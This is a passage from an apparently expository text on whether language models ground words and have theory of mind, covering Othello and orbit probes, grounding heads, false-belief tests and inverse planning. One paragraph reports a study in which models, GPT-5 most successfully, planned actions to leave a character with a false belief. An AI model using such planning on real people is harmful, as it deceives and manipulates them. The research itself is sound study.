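Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks in a similar way, using the fact that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They assigned each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled games, and checked the labels it gave to other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to all games that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. They scored each tendency so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language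 models, scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second after learning to predict Othello moves. A network of the same design that had never learned Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network more likely to rely on the board.

One explanation is that the network keeps only what it needs for predicting moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, so a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to tell them apart. Networks tended to treat such boards as similar. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, many of its boards were wrong but still allowed the same moves as the correct board.

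This result is consistent with Li and colleagues' interventions, which concerned the task the network had already learned. Their network used information about individual squares to predict legal moves, but a network that does this can still fail to rely on the board when it learns a different task. The result does weaken Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that pretraining favours models that track the situation behind a text. Training favours tracking only as much of the situation as prediction requires, which may be less than a person would track.

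The network's states may still be about planets even though it didn't learn Newton's law, just as Kepler could refer to Mars without knowing the law. Some of the failure may come from how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the tokens for neighbouring intervals start with unrelated vectors, so the network must learn which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly, as a linear probe for each coordinate had an R² of 0.86 and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Newton's law depends on distance, so a network that represents distance inaccurately is unlikely to find it.

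Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as numbers instead of tokens and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited how far back it could look, it developed internal representations of force. Over short intervals, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its current and previous ones, so a network that receives little else can't rely on fitting a curve to a long history. These results show that a network trained to predict can learn the underlying rule under the right conditions, but the researchers chose those conditions knowing which rule they wanted it to find.

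### From scenes to spoken words

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked how words become connected to scenes during training, which none of the experiments above tested. Wu and colleagues used CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with young children that includes notes on what is happening, such as a child "takes book from mother". They gave every word two tokens, one for when it appears in a note about the scene and another for when someone says it. To the network, the two tokens for "book" are as different as any two words, so it has to learn that they belong together.

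The researchers trained networks from random weights to predict the next token, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. They then tested the networks on 100 common nouns, using ten new contexts for each noun. In one context, the scene is a child asking for a new book, and the child then says "I love this", followed by a blank. In the matched version, the scene contains the noun that belongs in the blank, "book". In each of the 99 mismatched versions, one of the other nouns, such as "toy", replaces "book" in the scene.

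*Surprisal* is another name for the penalty used in pretraining, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, and is low for an expected word. If s(v | c, u) is the surprisal of the spoken noun v in context c when the scene contains the noun u, the *grounding information gain* for v is

G(v) = average over c and u ≠ v of [s(v | c, u) − s(v | c, v)].

Suppose the network gives "book" a probability of 0.20 when the scene contains a book, 0.02 when it contains a toy, and 0.05 when it contains a box. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 1.61, 3.91 and 3.00. The surprisal is 2.30 higher with the toy than with the book, and 1.39 higher with the box. The gain is the average of these two differences, 1.84. A gain of zero would mean that the scene made no difference on average.

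In transformers, the surprisal of the noun kept falling during training when the scene matched but levelled off early when it didn't, so the gain kept growing. The gain also grew in Mamba-2, a newer type of network that processes text in order without the attention that transformers use. Part of the gain may come from mismatched scenes being misleading. After a scene containing a toy, a network may give "toy" a higher probability and therefore give "book" a lower one than it would with no object in the scene. Wu and colleagues compared only matched and mismatched scenes, so they couldn't separate this effect from the help that a matched scene gives.

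The networks might have just learned which tokens often occur together. To check this, Wu and colleagues counted how many stretches of 512 tokens in the training data contained both tokens for each noun. Early in training, nouns with higher counts also had higher gains. Later this relation weakened while the gains kept growing, so they concluded that co-occurrence could not fully explain the gains. But the control only tests whether co-occurrence explains the *differences* between nouns. If a network needs 200 examples to learn a pair, the counts will no longer predict the gains once every pair has passed 200, even though the network learned each pair from co-occurrence.

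LSTMs, an older type of network, showed little gain, and the relation between gain and co-occurrence grew stronger during training. An LSTM compresses everything it has received into a fixed-size state, and Wu and colleagues attribute its failure to having no way to look up a particular earlier token. LSTMs aren't worse at tracking situations in general, though. In one of Vafa and colleagues' tests, which involved following a position along a line of five places, an LSTM relied on the true position more than a transformer did.

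### The parts that carry the link

A transformer's *attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wu and colleagues measured how much each head's attention contributed to predicting the spoken noun. In a 12-layer transformer, the connection between the scene token and this prediction was strongest in layers 7 to 9. They called a head an *aggregate head* if at least 30% of its contribution ran from the scene token to the position just before the spoken noun. *Gather heads*, mostly in layers 3 and 4, brought information from earlier tokens to the scene token.

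They then switched off the aggregate heads by setting their output to zero, and compared the result with switching off equally many randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows the average surprisal of the correct noun:

| Training steps | Aggregate heads (average) | No heads off | Random heads off | Aggregate heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
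| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |

By the end, switching off about seven heads raised surprisal by 0.85, while switching off random heads made almost no difference. If surprisal was measured in natural logarithms, the noun's typical probability fell by more than half. Switching off the gather heads had no such effect, perhaps because the simple test scenes contained little to gather.

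The intervention shows that the network uses these heads to predict the noun, but it is less clear that they carry the object's identity. Wu and colleagues selected heads whose contribution came largely from the scene token, so it is not very surprising that removing them hurt the prediction. Switching off a head also removes everything else it does. A more specific test would copy the output of the aggregate heads when the network processes a scene with a toy, then insert it when the network processes a scene with a book. If the heads carry the object's identity, the network should then predict "toy".

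### When the scene is also text

In this first setting, the "environment" consists of words. Someone watched a child take a book, recognised it and typed "book" into the transcript. The network learned to connect that token with another token for the same word. It could have learned to connect "dog" with "chien" in much the same way from French speech and English notes. Harnad would say that the network is still inside the Chinese-Chinese dictionary, since the scene token is as arbitrary as the spoken one and needs grounding too. Wu and colleagues describe this setting as a proxy and accept that one can view it as a study of how symbols become linked to one another.

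They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A separate network, trained only on images, turned each photograph into vectors for small patches, and these vectors replaced the scene tokens. For the mismatched version, an image generator painted over the object. As before, the gain grew during training, though less than with written scenes, and its relation to co-occurrence peaked early and then weakened.

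The researchers also found aggregate heads that carried information from the patches showing the object to the position before its name. At the end of training, switching these heads off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. Under a stricter definition, which required at least 90% of a head's contribution from the image to come from the object, surprisal was 8.40 with the aggregate heads off and 7.87 with random heads off. The researchers found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that accepts images, but did not test them systematically with interventions.

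This is much better evidence of grounding, because the patches depend on light from the object rather than on someone's description of it. The experiment comes close to Harnad's own model of naming. However, people who had looked at the photographs still supplied the names, and the network could not pick anything up or move to see it from another side. For text-trained models, the experiment mainly shows that training on next-token prediction can build a mechanism that connects two kinds of input, although a model that receives only text has just one kind.

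### What would count as evidence of reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière set three conditions for reference. Probes provide evidence about the first, information, and interventions provide evidence about the second, use. The third, selection, concerns the network's history. Wu and colleagues' record of how the heads developed during training comes closer to evidence of selection, but it shows only that the heads and the gain grew together.

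A better test would be to train one network on correctly paired photographs and conversations and another on the same material with the pairs scrambled, as Vong and colleagues did with one child's recordings. If aggregate heads appeared only in the first network, this would show that they formed because the photographs carried information about what people were saying.

The Othello network comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Its activity carries information about the squares, which it uses to predict moves and which was missing before training. Li and colleagues also found that a network trained on championship games relied on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal, as one would expect if training favours whatever helps with the task. But a program generated the 20 million random games, and nobody played them on a board. The network's states can be about positions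 in an abstract game, which is very different from being about physical things such as horses or books.

We need stronger evidence that Llama-2 uses its maps of place and time. If it has an internal state that represents Cairo's location, shifting that state north should change many answers together, including those about the weather, the length of the day and the distance to Athens. If only the answer about latitude changed, the state might just store Cairo's latitude as a number.

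It would be harder to show that a state tracks the thing itself rather than what people say about it. Suppose people in the training conversations often mistake cows for horses at dusk. A network that predicts their next word well should then produce "horse" for a cow in poor light, and intervening on its "horse" state would work whether that state tracked the animal or what people call it. But some conversations continue until the animal moos and someone corrects the mistake. A network that tracked the actual animal would predict this better, so training on longer conversations could favour a state that does so. Researchers could use a probe to look for this state before the animal moos, and then alter it. If the network still produced "horse" at first but no longer predicted the correction, the state would track the animal rather than what the speakers call it.

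## Tests of theory of mind in language models

Unlike a horse, a belief can't be shown to a network with a camera. People infer what someone believes from what that person says, does and has had a chance to see. Psychologists have tested this part of theory of mind in children since the 1980s, and researchers now give language models the same tests.

### Sally and Anne

The best-known test is a short story, which experimenters often act out with dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. Most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble is. By about five, most children say the basket, where Sally left it.

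Psychologists call this a *false-belief test*. Sally has to be wrong about where the marble is, because if Anne left it alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where it was, without considering what Sally believed. In another version, called *unexpected contents*, a child finds sweets in a crayon box and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

Passing is harder to interpret when a language model does it. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most of the work relied on false-belief tests, usually these two. Both stories appear in many textbooks and articles, the kind of text that models learn from. A model could pass by continuing a familiar pattern in which the person who left always looks where the object was first. Changing the names and objects prevents the model from repeating a memorised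 answer, but it can still follow the same pattern.

Other shortcuts work even on tests the model hasn't seen before. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of a fork that Anne leaves in the kitchen and Sally moves to the bedroom. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen because that is where forks usually are. Researchers therefore need control stories in which the usual answer is wrong, such as one where Anne watches Sally move the fork.

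### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 passed theory of mind tests about as well as nine-year-olds. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. Kosinski gave the model unfinished sentences about the story and recorded the probability of each possible next word. The model assigned a probability of 100% to "popcorn" when the sentence was about what Sam would see on opening the bag, and 99% to "chocolate" when it was about what she believed was inside. Kosinski argued that we must either accept that such models have theory of mind or doubt the tests we use on children.

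That same month, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details of Kosinski's stories so that the old answers no longer made sense. He altered the story about Sam and one about a cat. In the second story, John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and also leaves, and John comes back. GPT-3.5 gave the old answer every time:

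| Story | Alteration | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Bag | Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| Bag | A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
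| Cat | Both containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is *on* the containers, and John looks around | John thinks it is on the first one | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the first one | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the first one | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average. A program that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has scored over 99%, but it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that a test can be valid for children but not for a machine, because children have been exposed to far less language and probably work differently inside.

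Even trivial changes to the text affected the results. When the sentence about the transparent bag ended with what Sam "loves eating", GPT-3.5's most likely answer was popcorn, at 58%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported chocolate instead, apparently because the story contained an extra space. If an extra space can reverse an answer, a single pass or failure is weak evidence of how a model handles beliefs.

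Kosinski later tested eleven models on forty new tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the assistant who wrote the tasks did not know his hypothesis. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski had earlier compared the weaker GPT-3.5 with nine-year-olds, so these age comparisons evidently depend heavily on the tasks.

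People also have trouble with altered stories. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave 757 people alterations like Ullman's. The people failed on half of them, and the models did worse. Some alterations test physical knowledge as well as theory of mind. A reader who forgets that people can see through glass will get John's belief wrong even if they understand beliefs well. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) traced model errors on these stories to this kind of knowledge.

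### Irony and faux pas

Strachan and colleagues' main experiments compared three models with people on five kinds of test. They ran each test 15 times per model, and wrote new items for the tests that were already public. The table shows how each model did compared with people:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | equal | equal | equal |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
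| Hints | better | equal | worse |
| Stories about misdirection and similar tricks | better | equal | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | worse | better |

Nearly everyone got the false-belief stories right, but Strachan and colleagues point out that these may be easier for a model. A person has to set aside what they know about where the object is, a conflict that a model with no viewpoint of its own in the room may not face.

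The faux pas results were stranger, because the weakest model overall did best. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but its response to the key question was that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of the 349 responses from the GPT models stated that the speaker knew.

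Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. They might think of several possibilities but be unable to rank them. Or they might recognise the most likely one but avoid committing to it. The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time, which is consistent with the third explanation.

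However, a model that always said "didn't know" would also get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, which suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that they did, or gave no indication. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, as people's did. It was unsure in 42 of 90 cases when the story gave no indication, compared with 6 when the speaker seemed not to know and 17 when the speaker seemed to know. Llama-2 didn't distinguish between stories that gave no indication and stories that suggested knowledge. In every story, including the harmless ones, it also claimed that someone had said something wrong. Its high score on the original test probably came from a bias towards one answer.

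GPT-4's failure therefore came from caution. Strachan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training to reduce made-up facts made it cautious, but they did not test that directly. GPT-4's original answer is also defensible, since the story leaves out what Lisa knew, and the answer counts as an error only because most people are willing to guess.

### From beliefs to actions

People often use what someone else believes to predict what that person will do, but they seldom have to state the belief. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on both abilities with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The researchers asked the models whether Mary was likely to be aware of the mould, and whether she would pay for the chips or report the mould. They then told the models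 that she had paid, and asked if that was reasonable. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or believes, so a reader has to realise that nobody can see into a closed can.

In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The model has to choose whether the neighbour will keep away and alert animal control or offer to help carry it. The neighbour can't see the snake, so the right answer is the offer to help, but GPT-4o chose animal control. It made the same mistake when prompted to think step by step. It wrote that the toolbox held a snake and that the neighbour saw Emily with it, then concluded that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, without addressing whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

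The models usually got this right when asked directly. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Is the person aware? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

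A score of 15.3% is much worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must have been following some consistent but wrong approach. It may have judged whether buying the chips was a good idea using the reader's knowledge that they were mouldy. When Gu and colleagues included the first question and the model's own answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted behaviour correctly in 96.9% of cases and judged it correctly in 84.1%. It could evidently use the information about what Mary knew, but often didn't without a reminder. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, which still judged only 42.2% of cases correctly.

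The way the stories are written may partly explain the gap. Each one opens with a striking fact that the main character doesn't know, and readers tend to assume that such a fact will matter. Gu and colleagues also kept a story only if three people agreed that it worked as intended, so the remaining stories are clear to people.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a related distinction. They call predicting what others will do *literal* theory of mind, and adapting to it *functional* theory of mind. They argue that most existing tests measure only the first. In their simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by how many points the model lost per round compared with the best possible play:

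regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's score in round t and r*ₜ is the score from the best play.

Using separate prompts, the researchers also asked the model to predict its opponent's moves. Llama-2 70B was right 96.8% of the time. If it had always played the winning reply to its own prediction, it would have scored an average of 1.5 points less than the best reply whenever the prediction was wrong, for a regret of 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048. Its actual regret was 0.971, almost as bad as the 1.0 from choosing at random. It could predict that the next move would be rock but didn't play paper any more often.

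Difficulty understanding other minds explains at most part of this failure. A later model, Llama-3 70B, still had a regret of 0.238 when the researchers told it the opponent's actual next move. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds. The opponent also had no beliefs to understand, and a simple program that learned from the results did much better than Llama-2, with a regret of 0.083. Riemer and colleagues accept that such a program can do well, because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves and don't require a player to model anyone's mental states. Someone who thinks theory of mind requires a concept of belief would need a test that the simple program fails.

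A model can also act well while predicting poorly. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a regret of 0.074 but predicted only 63.7% of its opponent's moves. A model's predictions are therefore a poor guide to its actions, and vice versa.

### What should count as success

Hu and colleagues think researchers keep disagreeing about whether language models have theory of mind because they mean different things by "having" it. Some mean that a model infers the same mental state from an action as people do, while others mean that it uses the same computation to infer it. Most claims that models have theory of mind are based on matching answers, while most claims that they lack it use altered stories to argue that the computation differs. Both claims can be true of the same model, because it could match people's answers using a different computation.

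Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on the computation behind a model's answers. They draw an analogy with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and may reach up to touch the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects something red. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

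Matching people's answers is an odd standard because people make mistakes. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story about a violin that ends up in a different container from the one where its owner expects it. On average, people gave a probability of 59–71% that she would look where she had left it. Knowing where something really is makes people overestimate how likely others are to look there, an effect called the *curse of knowledge*. GPT-5 gave about 100% in every condition, which made its answers more accurate than people's and therefore less similar to them.

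The right computation is harder to specify. Hu and colleagues mention inverse planning, which infers someone's beliefs and goals by finding those that best explain their actions, but they don't claim that people necessarily reason this way. Behavioural tests can still provide some evidence about computation if they change the situation but keep the underlying principle. In the AGENT test, a system learns from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The researchers then test it on scenes where a barrier has a hole in it. A system that had learned only about bridges would not expect the person to go through the hole.

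Altered stories can serve the same purpose, but Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, warn that they can overstate or understate a model's ability. If developers train a model on examples it failed, it may pass the next test without reasoning any differently, like a multiplication program that adds each missed problem to a table of answers. Hu and colleagues call this *training away*, and recommend using open models that don't change between tests. A model may also fail because a story is long or confusing, or because the text suggests things that a scene with dolls would not. If a story explicitly says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may assume that she has to rely on the label.

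### Which failures persist

By 2026, reasoning models could handle most of Ullman's alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude on similar stories and found that they failed completely only with the transparent containers and the change from "in" to "on". In one of these stories, someone moves a flower that is in plain view. Claude called it a "classic false belief task" and said that the returning character wouldn't know where the flower was. The paper argues that such errors did not come simply from repeating a pattern from training, because a reader has to picture the scene to see that the change matters.

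Newer models also adapt much better to opponents. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how its choices would affect the player. GPT-5 did about as well as people, with an average payoff of 26.6. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, but reached 27.8 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people.

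These comparisons favour the models somewhat. People had three or four seconds for each choice, whereas each prompt gave the model the record of earlier rounds and GPT-5 could reason before it answered. Asking for a prediction also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance. The instruction may therefore help partly by changing how a model plays, for instance by making it switch more often, not only by improving its predictions of what its opponent will do.

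*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) asked models to plan actions that would leave a character with a particular belief. When the intended belief was false, GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of cases, people in about 55% and Claude Opus 4.1 in about 36%. A model that can do this is using the concept of belief to plan, not only answering questions about it. The models were given this goal, though, and the same ability could help someone correct a mistaken belief.

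It is less clear whether the gap between answering and acting has closed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this gap among the main criticisms of theory-of-mind tests, but it cites Riemer and colleagues, who tested older models. *EnactToM* (2026) is a newer test of functional theory of mind for embodied agents.

The newest models still often make mistakes on questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested models on 1,800 of these questions, having them reason step by step without their extended thinking modes. GPT-6 Sol got 59.4% right, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. A more structured method called HOPTRACE raised all four scores to between 70% and 73%, so part of the difficulty lay in how the models worked through the questions. An earlier study by Street and colleagues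 found that GPT-4 could beat people at questions with six levels of belief, which suggests that the number of levels is not the only source of difficulty.

The results on transparent containers and mouldy chips come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. High scores would be most convincing on new stories, because developers have had years to train models on the published ones.

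### What tests in text leave out

If a model correctly predicts where a character will look for a moved object when the character sees the move, hears about it or looks through glass, it has information about how beliefs depend on evidence. The more varied the stories, the harder it is to explain the model's success by a pattern such as "people look in the original location". But many computations can give the same answers, so even with a perfect score, finding out which one a model uses requires evidence from inside the network.

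The stories in these tests also state things that a person would otherwise have to work out. When a story says that Sam "cannot see what is inside the bag", the writer has already noticed that the bag is opaque and inferred what Sam can see. Outside a story, a person has to judge this from where someone is standing and which way they are facing. The alterations that reasoning models still failed were about what is visible in a room, which suggests that text often leaves such facts unstated and that models don't always infer them. This doesn't prove that a model needs eyes to get them right, because a person blind from birth can learn that others can see through glass.

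Text is probably a better source for social concepts than for colours, because people constantly explain each other's behaviour in words. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that children's reasoning about beliefs is also linked to how much language they have been exposed to. But children can also test what they have learned. If a girl hides her brother's toy and expects him to look under the bed, she soon finds out whether she was right. Games give a model some of this feedback, though in Riemer's and Sohail's experiments the opponent was a program and each move reached the model as text.

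A test of social grounding could involve a customer who forgets his umbrella on a chair in a shop. While he is away, a shop assistant moves it to a cupboard. A robot that has watched through its cameras must decide whether the customer needs help finding the umbrella when he returns. He does if the cupboard is wooden, but not if it is glass and he is facing it. Researchers could also give the robot's model a written account of each scene that doesn't mention what the customer can see. If the model succeeded with the text but failed with the cameras, it would have a usable concept of belief that it couldn't yet connect to the people it sees.

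## How the beliefs and goals of other people are computed

If a man opens a door, looks inside, closes it and walks away, most people will guess that he was looking for something and didn't find it. Psychologists have a mathematical theory of how people could make such inferences, and researchers have looked for similar computations in neural networks.

### Inverse planning

Planning goes from beliefs and desires to actions. A student who wants Mexican food and thinks the Mexican truck is behind a building will walk round the building. *Inverse planning* goes from actions back to beliefs and desires. An observer considers the combinations of beliefs and desires the student might have, and estimates how likely he would be to act as he did under each one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this as a model of how people understand actions in *Action understanding as inverse planning*.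 Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used it to infer beliefs and desires together in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

For a single action A, their formula is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

Here S is the situation, P is what the person sees, D is what they want, and B covers their beliefs before (B₀) and after (B₁) they see it. The formula is an application of Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to read from right to left:

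1. Pr(B₀, D, S) is how plausible the combination was before the observer saw any action.
2. Pr(P | S) is the probability that the person sees P in that situation. In the model, people see whatever is in their line of sight.
3. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how seeing it changes their beliefs.
4. Pr(A | B₁, D) is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would choose the action. It is proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), where each step of walking costs a little. If β is large, the person nearly always chooses the best action. If it is small, they often choose a worse one.

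In Baker and colleagues' main example, a campus has two parking spots for food trucks, one near a student's office and one behind a building. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. No Mexican truck appears in the animation, so they couldn't have identified his favourite just from which truck he walked towards.

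A small version of the calculation, with invented numbers, gives the same result. Suppose the student's favourite food is worth 10 points to him, his second choice 6 and his least favourite 2. He loses 2 points by walking round the building and another 2 by walking back. He is 80% sure which of the other two trucks is there.

If he ranks the foods Mexican, Korean, Lebanese and expects the Mexican truck, going straight to the Korean truck is worth 6 points. Going to look is worth

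0.8 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (6 − 4) = 6.8 points,

since he may have to come back. With β = 1, he goes to look with probability e^6.8 / (e^6.8 + e^6) = 0.69. Once he finds the Lebanese truck, eating there is worth 2 points and going back is worth 4, so he goes back with probability 0.88. The probability of both actions is about 0.61. (The factors for perception and belief are 1, because he can't see the far spot until he gets round the building and certainly sees it then.)

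The table compares this explanation with three others, all equally plausible beforehand:

| Ranking | Expects | Goes to look | Turns back | Both | Probability after both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 90% |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 3% |
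| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Lebanese | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.3% |

A student who liked Korean food best would have had little reason to look behind the building, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed there.

### How well it fits people's judgements

Baker and colleagues showed 73 such scenarios to 16 people, who rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the walker's path and had to infer where three food carts were. The researchers compared the full model with two simplified versions and with a formula that used only cues from movement, such as whether the walker was heading towards a truck. The table shows how well each predicted people's average ratings in scenarios that the researchers had not used to set its parameters:

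| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Only the full model did well in all three columns. But the movement formula predicted belief ratings almost as well as the full model, so those ratings are weak evidence that people reason about a plan. The formula had ten adjustable weights for the first experiment, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters. The second experiment is more convincing, because the formula had 48 weights there and still did much worse than the full model.

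The correlation of 0.91 for desires also came almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or turning back. Among scenarios of the same type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings of desire. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the walker's behaviour made no rational sense, so the results don't show how people interpret such behaviour.

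Baker and colleagues claim that people's judgements match the result of this inference, but leave open which steps people take to reach it. Exact planning takes too much computation in complicated situations, so people must use some approximation. They also suggest that people may assume others are more rational than they are, in which case the model could describe observers correctly even though the people they watch don't behave as it assumes.

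### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If an agent can see everything relevant, its beliefs are no longer in doubt, and an observer only has to infer what it is trying to get. Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that increases it. The inverse problem starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function, R, that would explain it. In its Bayesian form, the rule is a shorter version of Baker and colleagues' formula:

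Pr(R | A) ∝ Pr(A | R) × Pr(R).

Many reward functions can explain any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with all behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Doubling every reward in the food-truck example, including the penalties for walking, leaves the student's best choices unchanged. If he sometimes makes mistakes, doubling the rewards and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities for his choices, so an observer can't tell whether he is pursuing strong desires carelessly or mild ones carefully.

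Or suppose the student gains 3 points whenever he reaches the corner of the building and loses them whenever he leaves. Every route to a truck is worth the same as before, so his behaviour doesn't show that he likes the corner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together reward functions that a given kind of data can't distinguish, and points out that the remaining ambiguity doesn't always matter. An observer can ignore the corner when predicting where the student will eat on the present campus. But if a truck moved to the corner, a student who ate there would keep his 3 points, so the reward functions with and without those points could lead to different choices.

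*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites work which found that watching the same agent in several situations can help identify its reward. Without such observations, researchers have to add assumptions about which rewards are plausible. People presumably do this too, for example when they assume that a student walks past a truck because of the food and not because he likes corners.

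Uncertainty about beliefs adds to the ambiguity. With the numbers above, the student gains from looking behind the building only if he thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above two in three. If Mexican food were worth 20 points to him instead of 10, a chance above one in four would be enough. His walk could therefore mean that he was fairly confident of finding the truck or that he was very keen on Mexican food.

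### A network that learns to predict agents

Baker and colleagues' model starts with a theory of how minds work. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, wanted a network to learn about agents without being given one. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts:

1. The *character net* reads records of an agent's past behaviour and summarises what is distinctive about that agent in a vector.
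2. The *mental state net* reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with the first vector, and produces a second one.
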